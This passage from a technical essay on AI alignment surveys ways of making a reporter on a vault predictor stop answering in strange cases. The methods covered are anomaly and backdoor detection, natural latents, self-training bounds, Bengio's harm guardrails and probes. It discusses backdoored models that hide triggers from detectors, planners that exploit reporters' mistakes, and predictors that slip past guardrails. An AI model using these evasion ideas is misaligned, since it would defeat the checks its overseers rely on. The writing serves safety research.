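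| The thief tampers with the sensors | 0.1% |

The engineers can separate the four reasons but don't know which of them is tampering. They call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the recordings, and they reject a new case if any plausibly good set leaves out the reason behind it. If ε is 0.5%, tampering is the only reason rare enough to leave out, so they reject only the tampering cases. If ε is 1%, they can also leave out the alarm, so they also reject plans that rely on it. If ε is 0.05%, they can't leave out any reason, so they accept tampering.

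The method also depends on what counts as part of an explanation. ARC wants the parts to resemble terms in a sum, like the rows of the table. If engineers could include or exclude individual cases at will, they would learn nothing from the test. The same problem arises with the reporter that makes an exception whenever actuators 3 and 7 move together.

A more serious problem is that the owner wants plans that protect his diamond in new ways. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the familiar recordings, a clever defence that stops a thief makes it appear safe for a new reason. The detector may then flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering.

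ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence succeeds, the diamond stays safe and produces both the camera image and the reading on the plate. A thief who hides a theft has to fool the camera and the plate separately. Engineers could look for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet, and accept new plans that work through that point. ARC thought this plausible for simple explanations but mostly set it aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

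### Tests with planted triggers

Researchers can test some of these ideas without a full theory of explanation by planting an abnormal mechanism in a network. For instance, an image classifier might recognise aeroplanes by features such as wings, but also label any picture with a certain checkerboard pattern as an aeroplane. Such a hidden trigger is called a backdoor.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) looks for backdoors by making many small changes to a network's parameters. After each change, the method records the network's loss on a new input and on a small set of trusted inputs. The loss is higher when the network is less confident in its original answer. A change that damages the wing detector should raise the loss on all ordinary aeroplanes but have little effect on the checkerboard picture. If the losses on the new input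 barely correlate with those on the trusted inputs, the method flags the new input.

On a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues' method averaged a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. However, they chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which users couldn't do without knowing which inputs contain triggers. When only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers, their method scored 0.63 and the best alternative scored 0.59.

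The results on language models were stronger, with AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00. One model responded abnormally whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Another had been trained to hide its trigger from detectors that examine activations, and the best of those detectors scored 0.91 on it.

Planted triggers may be unusually easy to find this way. As Keenan and colleagues argue, a hidden mechanism must rely mostly on parameters that can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would probably expose it. But a predictor with a good model of physics might not need a separate mechanism for tampering. It could use the same equations to forecast both a theft and a quiet night. If so, the losses might rise and fall together, and the theft would go undetected. The user also needs trusted inputs that the network handles by its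 normal mechanism, and has to choose a threshold, such as one that flags 5% of those inputs.

ARC has since concentrated on how to find explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, describes anomaly detection as one of two tasks ARC chose to define precisely when an explanation is good enough. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, at least as accurately as by running it on sample inputs. An ARC researcher hopes to do this by detecting structure as it forms during training and using it to improve the predictions.

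In the post *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's returning executive director writes that finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck. ARC has recently spent little time on defining training goals in terms of what causes the patterns in the data, the part of its plan closest to the vault example. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%. The director also estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI.

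*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* explains why a theorist who left ARC after a little more than a year became sceptical of the approach. In a later comment on the series, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than in 2025.

### Concepts that any good model would share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one agent's model must have a counterpart in another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Here Alice could be the owner of the vault and Bob the predictor. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

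- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. If X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated regions of the gas, someone could work out the temperature from either one. Once they knew the temperature, the details of one region would reveal almost nothing more about the other.

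Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent satisfies mediation, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. When Bob's latent is held at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each still determines Alice's latent. A quantity that is determined by either of two independent variables must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent corresponds to a single value of Alice's.

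They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each observable alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem helps explain why a translation between a human's model and an AI's should exist, a question Christiano and colleagues left open. A translation must exist if the owner's concept is natural, he and the predictor agree about the observables, and the predictor's latents satisfy mediation. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the translation, which could still be more complicated than simulating the owner.

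Real concepts usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the error in mediation, which measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's latent. Let ε_red be the error in redundancy, which is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains when one knows only X₁ or only X₂. With both errors in bits, the theorem says that someone who knows Bob's latent has at most

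ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. Alice's latent is whether the first batch has more heads or more tails. The second batch nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is almost fair, so ε_red is about 0.058 bits. Bob's latent is the coin's bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch.

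These errors are averages over the probability distribution that Alice and Bob share. If the camera leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there in one case in a million, and none in the rest, the average is only a millionth of a bit. But a planner might choose exactly that one case, and the average would be no useful guide to the uncertainty in it. Even with no error, the theorem places no constraint on cases to which Alice and Bob give zero probability.

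Engineers could apply the theorem again to the cases a planner is likely to choose, but they would have to show that its conditions also hold for those cases. One condition is that the owner and the predictor make the same forecasts. If the owner doesn't understand the plan, he may have no forecast for the predictor to match.

The method can also fail because of the choice of observables. If X₁ is the camera image and redundancy holds exactly, the image alone determines the latent, so the latent has the same value for a real diamond as for a perfect picture of one. For the latent to represent the diamond itself, X₁ and X₂ would have to be parts of the world that the sensors measure, such as two regions of the stone. The predictor may model those parts, but the engineers would first have to find where its computation represents them.

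An engineer could turn Wentworth and Lorell's theorem into a stopping rule, although they do not present it as one. The reporter would estimate both errors for the kind of situation a plan would create, and answer only if their sum was small enough.

### Several extensions and a human choice

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, proposes a different approach called concept extrapolation. When a concept could extend to new situations in more than one way, the system produces several candidate extensions and asks a human to choose between them.

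In the paragliding example, the system would find the four rules that fit the list of pilots who may and may not fly alone. It could then ask the organisers about a pilot with experience but no licence. If they let him fly alone, two rules would remain, and the organisers' answer about a pilot with a licence but no experience would decide between them.

At best, each YES or NO answer eliminates half the candidates, so choosing among 1,000 takes at least 10 questions. It can take many more if each candidate is a contrived rule with its own exception. The system therefore has to leave out most such candidates before it asks anything, and it could leave out the extension the person would have wanted.

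Concept extrapolation and active learning both ask a person about cases where the system's hypotheses disagree. An active learner assumes that the person already knows the answer, while concept extrapolation can treat the reply as a decision. The person then supplies the system's information about values. But the system no longer learns only from easy cases, so it isn't an automated ontology identifier as Flint and co-authors define it.

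The reply may also be unreliable, since people often change their answers about borderline cases. If the system treats one hurried reply as permanent, it may fix a boundary for the concept that the person would draw differently the next day.

### The mirrored dog and the reassembled diamond

Suppose a reporter without a stopping rule would answer YES when asked "Is the dog healthy?" after the operation that mirrors its body, and YES when asked "Is the same diamond in the vault?" after a machine takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it atom by atom. The table shows what each proposal would probably change.

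| Proposal | Mirrored dog | Reassembled diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | No answer if the measured features reflect handedness, otherwise YES | No answer if the features cover the whole plan, YES if they cover only the end |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | No answer if the explanation covers how the body persists, possibly YES if it covers only how the organs work | No answer, but possibly YES with the second sensor |
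| Natural latents | No answer | Depends on the observables |
| Concept extrapolation | Asks the owner, if the candidates differ about this dog | Asks the owner |

All familiar dogs have the same handedness, so a distance score will be high for a mirrored dog if the predictor represents handedness in the numbers that the detector uses. A predictor that only forecasts video of the operating theatre might not represent handedness, because the mirrored dog looks well for several days. A detector that flags the mirrored dog would also flag the harmless mirrored amethyst.

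Whether mechanistic anomaly detection detects the mirrored dog depends on what the engineers explain. A dog normally looks the same after an operation because most of its body is unchanged. That explanation fails for the mirrored dog, as it does for a diamond replaced with an exact replica. But the engineers might explain only why the dog looks well afterwards, for example because its heart pumps blood and its lungs take in air. That explanation would hold for the mirrored dog until it starved.

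"Healthy" and "healthy and not mirrored" have the same value for every dog that the owner and the predictor expect to meet, so the natural latents theorem treats them as a single variable. It gives no reason to prefer either one for a mirrored dog.

Concept extrapolation could reveal the danger if one candidate interpretation of "healthy dog" requires sound organs and another requires that the dog can live on the food available to it. The system would have to explain that the two interpretations now give different answers, and the owner would learn that his dog couldn't live on that food. If the system asked only whether a mirrored dog counts as healthy, an owner who had never heard of molecular handedness might well say yes.

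In the diamond example, choosing the observables for a natural latent can amount to choosing what "the same diamond" means. Suppose X₁ is the stone before the plan and X₂ is the stone after it. Its shape and pattern of flaws are visible in both, so they can pass the redundancy test, which favours the form reading. If the engineers add a third observable, the cloud of loose atoms halfway through, redundancy fails because nobody can recover the shape from the cloud alone. This result is close to the history reading. The number of carbon atoms is the same at all three times, so an engineer who cared only about that number would get a YES, as on the matter reading.

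The second sensor could have a similar effect on mechanistic anomaly detection. After the machine rebuilds the stone, a real diamond again produces both the camera image and the pressure-plate reading. If the engineers accept any plan that works through this common cause, they may accept the reassembled stone, and perhaps a perfect replica. So the change that lets clever defences through could remove the protection that ARC's original test gave.

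### Where the judgement enters

Engineers can compute the distances, explanations and entropies in these proposals without describing human values, and a very strict threshold could stop a reporter from answering in almost every strange case. To get a useful reporter, however, the engineers must make a value judgment about how many good plans they are willing to lose for each bad one they avoid.

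Out-of-distribution detection requires further judgments about which cases count as familiar and which features to use. In mechanistic anomaly detection, people decide which pattern needs an explanation and which recordings to trust. ε is partly a factual estimate of how much tampering those recordings contain, but the margin engineers add to it reflects how much they fear missing a theft. The theorem on natural latents involves no values, but to use it to decide when to stop, people must choose a threshold and a set of observables.

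All three methods require the engineers to make these choices in advance, perhaps before anybody has thought of mirroring a dog. Concept extrapolation lets the owner decide after the system has found the strange case, but this helps him only if the system's description of the mirrored dog includes the fact that it will starve.

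## Guarantees that allow a small chance of error

A stopping rule with a threshold will sometimes let a bad case through, so engineers who rely on one give up the write-up's guarantee that a reporter never wrongly answers YES. One commenter in the forum discussion thought nobody could provide this guarantee anyway, because no finite amount of evidence makes anyone 100% sure. On this view, engineers could ask for something like 99% certainty at most.

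A learner can be certain of an answer if it knows that the true rule belongs to a given class, but engineers can't be certain of that either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The agent may instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true, as the human simulator does. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that will probably produce an honest agent.

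A co-author accepted that expecting perfect accuracy was unreasonable and that the safety guarantee probably had to be weaker. Flint and co-authors already suspected that engineers could repeat the procedure under a much weaker guarantee. Whether they can depends partly on what a "99%" guarantee refers to. It could be the chance that a particular YES is right, the share of unsafe cases that the reporter refuses to approve, or the chance that training produces a reporter that never gives a wrong YES.

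### When guesses become training data

Suppose each new YES has a 99% chance of being right, and the engineers add 100 of them to the training data. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the engineers to be 99% sure of the whole batch, each answer would need about a 99.99% chance of being right. If the errors are not independent, 100 answers that are each 99% likely to be right could have anywhere from a zero chance of all being right, if no two are ever wrong together, to a 99% chance, if they are always wrong together.

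A commenter made a similar calculation for a vault with 20 actuators, each either on or off. Half of the 2²⁰ combinations are safe, and the procedure adds one of them per round, so it needs about 524,000 rounds. If the predictor is wrong once in every 1,024 decisions, the chance that the procedure never adds an unsafe combination is about 10⁻²²³.

This refutes any claim of perfection, but the expected number of wrong labels is only about 512, so 99.9% of the labels would still be right. That would be excellent for many purposes. However, the calculation assumes that each round is as reliable as the first, and there is no reason to expect this when a reporter trains on its own guesses.

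The threshold example shows how reliability can fall even when every step looks safe. Suppose its 30 remaining thresholds, from 41 to 70, are equally likely. Case 69 is then a YES unless the threshold is exactly 70, so its probability is 29/30, or 97%. A learner that accepts any label with a probability of at least 95% adds this YES to its data and discards the threshold of 70. Of the 29 thresholds left, 28 make case 68 a YES, which is again 97%. The learner can continue this way down to case 59, with each new label appearing at least 95% likely. But given only the human labels, case 59 is a YES for just 19 of the 30 thresholds, or 63%.

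Another commenter described a version without this problem, in which the learner becomes less confident as it extends a concept further from the labelled cases. In the example, it would give YES a probability of 97% at case 69, 67% at case 60 and 50% at case 55. The commenter thought the paradox came entirely from trusting the learner's guesses as much as the original examples. If the engineers require 99% confidence, this learner answers none of the 29 open cases.

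### Several reporters that agree

A co-author proposed making the guesses more reliable by training several predictors and reporters on the same data and accepting only what all the reporters approve. The aim was to turn a 99% guarantee into a 99.9% one. If two reporters each wrongly approve 1% of unsafe cases and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.01% of unsafe cases.

The co-author anticipated the objection that reporters trained on the same data won't make independent errors, and suggested giving them different sensors, such as a camera, a microphone and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Another commenter replied that no two sets of sensor data are completely different, because the same laws of physics apply to both. A good replica of a diamond looks right to a camera, has the right shape for a lidar and makes no more noise than the original. The reporters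 also learn from the same people, who may have mislabelled some cases and never thought of others.

Even a small overlap in the reporters' errors limits how far requiring agreement can reduce wrongful approvals. If a tenth of each reporter's errors are shared by all of them, they will all wrongly approve 0.1% of unsafe cases, and adding more reporters won't reduce this.

The commenter also gave an extreme example in which each case is a number between 0 and 1. The true answer is YES up to 0.5 and NO above it. Every reporter answers at random up to 0.5, wrongly answers YES between 0.5 and 0.51, and answers NO above 0.51. Each reporter gives a wrong YES in 1% of all cases, and so does any combination of them.

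The commenter's point was that the combined guarantee is still 99%, but the combination is in fact much worse than a single reporter. If each random answer is equally likely to be YES or NO, every extra reporter halves the number of correct approvals and removes none of the wrong ones:

| Reporters that must agree | Correct YES, as a share of all cases | Wrong YES, as a share of all cases | Share of YES answers that are wrong |
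|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 1% | 95% |

The example is artificial, but it shows that agreement between reporters is good evidence only if they are more likely to agree on right answers than on wrong ones. Engineers could check this on cases that people can label, but not on the cases for which they need the reporters.

### A planner searching through the answers

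Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans for the vault, of which 100 are safe. The reporter approves 50 of the safe plans and 9 (1%) of the 900 unsafe ones. So 9 of its 59 approvals, or about 15%, are wrong, even though it rejects 99% of unsafe plans.

The share of wrong approvals grows as the planner searches more widely. If it considers 9,000 more plans and none of them is safe, the reporter will approve about 90 of them. Then 99 of its 149 approvals, or 66%, are wrong. The reporter's error rate has not changed, but a smaller share of the plans it examines are safe.

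These figures assume that the planner picks at random from the approved plans. A real planner would pick the approved plan that scores best on something else, such as cost, and some dangerous plans may score better than safe ones. Putting a fake diamond in front of a camera is probably cheaper than stopping a skilled thief. If the cheapest approved plan is one of the nine mistakes, a planner that minimizes cost will choose it every time. The planner can't tell a wrong approval from a right one, so looking for a clearly safe plan helps it avoid ambiguous cases but not these mistakes.

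For the original 1,000 plans, engineers using one reporter could keep wrong approvals below 1% of all approvals only if the reporter approved no more than about one unsafe plan in 1,800. Two independent reporters could meet the 1% limit with a higher error rate each. If each approves half the safe plans and 1% of the unsafe ones, both will approve about 25 of the same safe plans and an average of 0.09 of the same unsafe ones, so only 0.4% of their joint approvals will be wrong. But if both approve the same nine unsafe plans, 9 of their 34 joint approvals (26%) are wrong, which is a higher share than with one reporter.

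### Self-training while the world changes gradually

Learning theorists have studied a procedure similar to the write-up's, in which a classifier labels new data and then trains on its own labels. In gradual domain adaptation, engineers start with labelled examples from one setting (the source) and want a classifier for a very different setting (the target). They also have unlabelled examples from settings in between. They train a classifier on the source examples and use it to label the examples from the first intermediate setting. They then train a new classifier on those labels and repeat the process with each setting until they reach the target.

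Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this by training a classifier to label students in American high-school portraits as male or female. A classifier trained on photographs from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on others from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Training it on its own labels for the later photographs raised the 75% to 77%, and repeating that process step by step through the intermediate years raised it to 84%.

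They also prove a bound on how much the classifier can deteriorate. It applies to linear classifiers with limited weights, and they measure performance by a loss between 0 and 1 that penalises both wrong answers and right answers too close to the decision boundary. They assume that:

- in every setting, some classifier of this kind has a low loss;
- from one setting to the next, the examples of each class move by at most ρ, which is less than the margin 1/R that the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the data;
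- the proportion of YES cases stays the same;
- the data are not too large on average.

If the initial loss is α₀, then with high probability the loss after T shifts is at most

β^(T+1) × (α₀ + sampling error), where β = 2/(1 − ρR).

Since β is at least 2, the bound at least doubles with every shift. Suppose ρR is 0.2, so that β is 2.5, and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. An initial loss of 0.1% then gives a bound of 24% after five shifts. After seven shifts the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the loss.

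Kumar and colleagues show that this growth can actually occur by constructing examples in which the loss doubles every two shifts until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. A loss of 0.1% could reach 50% in 20 shifts. But a classifier that starts with no loss never makes an error if the classes remain perfectly separable and the data are unlimited. So under these assumptions, the write-up's repetition works if the first reporter is perfect but may fail badly if it is slightly wrong.

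A different analysis gives a more hopeful bound. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, show that the final error is at most the initial error plus terms on the order of

TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of examples in each setting, and Δ is the average distance between consecutive settings, taking both the examples and their true labels into account. The bound covers neural networks as well as linear classifiers, provided that neither the classifier's output nor the loss can change too abruptly and that the class of classifiers isn't too complex. The error now grows by addition instead of multiplication. If each shift adds at most two percentage points, an initial error of 0.1% is at most 14.1% after seven shifts. The two results are compatible, because this bound lets the error grow even from zero.

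It also implies a best number of intermediate steps. With too few, each shift is large, and with too many, the small errors from each round of training add up. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on four datasets. Newer methods try to choose a better path between source and target. One of them, in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), reaches 87.6% on the portraits, although not all studies divide the photographs the same way.

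For an identifier, the main difficulty is the assumption about labels. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) explicitly assumes that the true labels of most examples change little from one step to the next. The diamond that turns to dust in a million steps changes very little at each one, but at some point the word "diamond" no longer applies. To know that the bound holds, engineers must already know how the word applies along the path, which is what they wanted the reporter to find out. The bounds also limit only the average error in each setting, so a planner could still choose cases where the errors occur.

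### Bounding the probability of harm

A guarantee would be more useful to a planner if its small chance of failure covered all the plans together instead of each one separately. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a bound of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider several theories about the world that fit the data equally well, one of which is right, though we don't know which. Each theory gives an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm. The average of these estimates may be too low, because the wrong theories can pull it below the true probability. The highest estimate can't be too low, because the correct theory's estimate is one of those compared.

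In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so engineers give each theory a prior probability before seeing any data and update it by Bayes' rule. A theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. Let δ be the chance of failure that the engineers will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the committee. While it remains, the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

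For example, suppose the engineers begin with 20 equally likely theories, each with a prior of 5%, and accept a 1% chance of failure. They must choose α below 0.05%. The data eliminate 17 theories and leave three:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability that the plan causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by how likely each theory is, is 0.87%. A guardrail that blocks plans with more than a 5% risk would allow this plan if it used the average. It blocks the plan because it uses the cautious estimate, which is 60% while theory C is still on the committee.

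The bound holds at every moment and for every action, with a single 1% chance of failure covering them all, however the data arise. A planner can therefore search through any number of plans without making failure more likely. Like the unanimity rule for version spaces, the bound fails if the true hypothesis isn't among those considered. Bengio and colleagues require the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero, and the engineers can't calculate a safe value of α without some idea of how large that prior is.

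The bound limits only the risk of each action, so the total risk can grow over a long series. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of causing harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

Caution also reduces the reward an agent earns, as an experiment with a simulated slot machine showed. The machine had ten arms with unknown rewards, and it exploded if a single reward was too high. An agent played up to 25 rounds while a guardrail blocked arms that seemed too dangerous. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the machine often exploded. With values in between, the guardrail performed roughly like one that used the average estimate. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005,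 which is well within the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

### What "harm" must already mean

In this bound, harm is an event to which every theory gives a probability. Bengio and colleagues assume that somebody has specified the event, perhaps in ordinary language, and that the theories include the different ways to interpret the specification. They leave the problem of producing the data about harm to future work.

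Suppose the owner considers it harm if the same diamond is no longer in the vault. A plan would take the diamond apart and rebuild it. The plan does no harm on the matter and form readings, but it does on the history reading. The three readings predict the same observations, so the data never change their relative probabilities. If the history reading starts with a reasonable share of the probability and α is small, it stays on the committee and the guardrail blocks the plan.

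The engineers don't have to decide which reading is correct, because they can apply the theorem to each one as if it were the true one. If each application has a 1% chance of failure, the bound holds for all three readings with a probability of at least 97%. The guarantee therefore still works for a concept with gaps, and the committee acts much like Fine's test across all admissible readings. But somebody still has to list the readings and give each enough weight. If the history reading starts with a tiny probability, it may be left off the committee from the start, even though no evidence counts against it.

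Two theories can also differ over whether the event is harm itself or the system's record of harm, which is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. Both fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If a thief tampers with it, the wrong theory will fit better, because the system only ever observes the record. Bengio and colleagues note that with a small α, both theories stay on the committee until the first failure. The guardrail can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering itself as harm. This is an advantage over picking whichever reporter fits the labels best, but it works only if the correct theory is among the candidates.

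### Scientist AI

The 2024 paper left open how to state harm in natural language and how to allow for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities. Bengio and others have since worked on both problems in Scientist AI, a design they set out in 2025. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest safety argument for the design so far.

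The predictor learns from data in which most text is recorded as a claim that a certain person made. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate. The vault's owner could then ask whether the diamond is in the vault, instead of what a person watching the video would say. This is a direct attempt to get the translator's answer rather than the simulator's.

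The design works only if the predictor interprets the factual wording as intended in cases where nobody can check the answer. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that engineers should test, for example by checking that answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They say the design only partly solves ELK, since a network could encode beliefs that it never expresses in words.

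Every statement in the system is either true or false. People may interpret a statement in several ways, and the predictor can spread its probability over those interpretations, but the accuracy guarantees cover only claims with a definite truth value. The design therefore reintroduces a restriction similar to the write-up's, which limits C to cases that have an answer.

A guardrail checks each prediction before release. It compares the odds of a harmful event H if the system releases the prediction with the odds if it stays silent, and withholds the prediction if the increase is too large. The main theorem concerns the danger that training produces a predictor which systematically underestimates harm and so gets past its own guardrail. It says that

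chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained networks with roughly the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

If C is finite, the inequality follows from simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors, which random networks rarely have. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system. Red-teamers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors at one level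 of loss, but confirming a value would be much harder.

The theorem also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian estimate from the available data, whereas the 2024 bound limited the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power. A predictor that misapplies "diamond" because its data never covered the case would be making such a mistake. Ontology identification is therefore largely outside the theorem, although it affects whether the predictor's answers about harm mean what people think.

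The designers must choose H themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect H is enough for their purposes, because it is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor is never trained to avoid it.

Small risks can also add up in this design. Suppose each release may raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, which multiplies the odds by about 1.05. If the effects of 100 releases add, they multiply the odds by 148 and raise a risk of 0.1% to 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that safe individual releases don't guarantee a safe series, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. They also assume that silence is the safe option, which it isn't for an owner whose vault a thief is about to enter.

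A planner could also still undermine the predictor's accuracy. The argument for accuracy is that confident errors become rare among the questions the system is likely to receive. But after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions, and a planner that searches for reassuring answers could make those questions common.

### Probes trained on easy questions

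Researchers have trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, and measured how well they can read the model's internal knowledge on questions harder than the training questions. A probe is a small version of a reporter. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues is about training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't directly cover methods that use the network's activations.

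The "quirky" language models of 2023 had learned to make errors when the prompt mentioned Bob, so their answers to those prompts were much worse at separating true statements from false ones, as measured by AUROC. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the lost AUROC, and 75% when the questions were harder than those it was trained on. For example, if the AUROC had fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, recovering 75% of the loss would raise it to 0.8.

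This is encouraging evidence that easy labels can lead to knowledge the model doesn't report, but it is still far from a 99% guarantee. The hard questions had known answers, so they test whether a probe can cope with difficulty, not whether it can handle cases where it is unclear if the concept applies. AUROC also measures how well a probe ranks statements across a whole test set, so a probe with a high score could still give its most confident YES to a false statement, and a planner might act on that statement.
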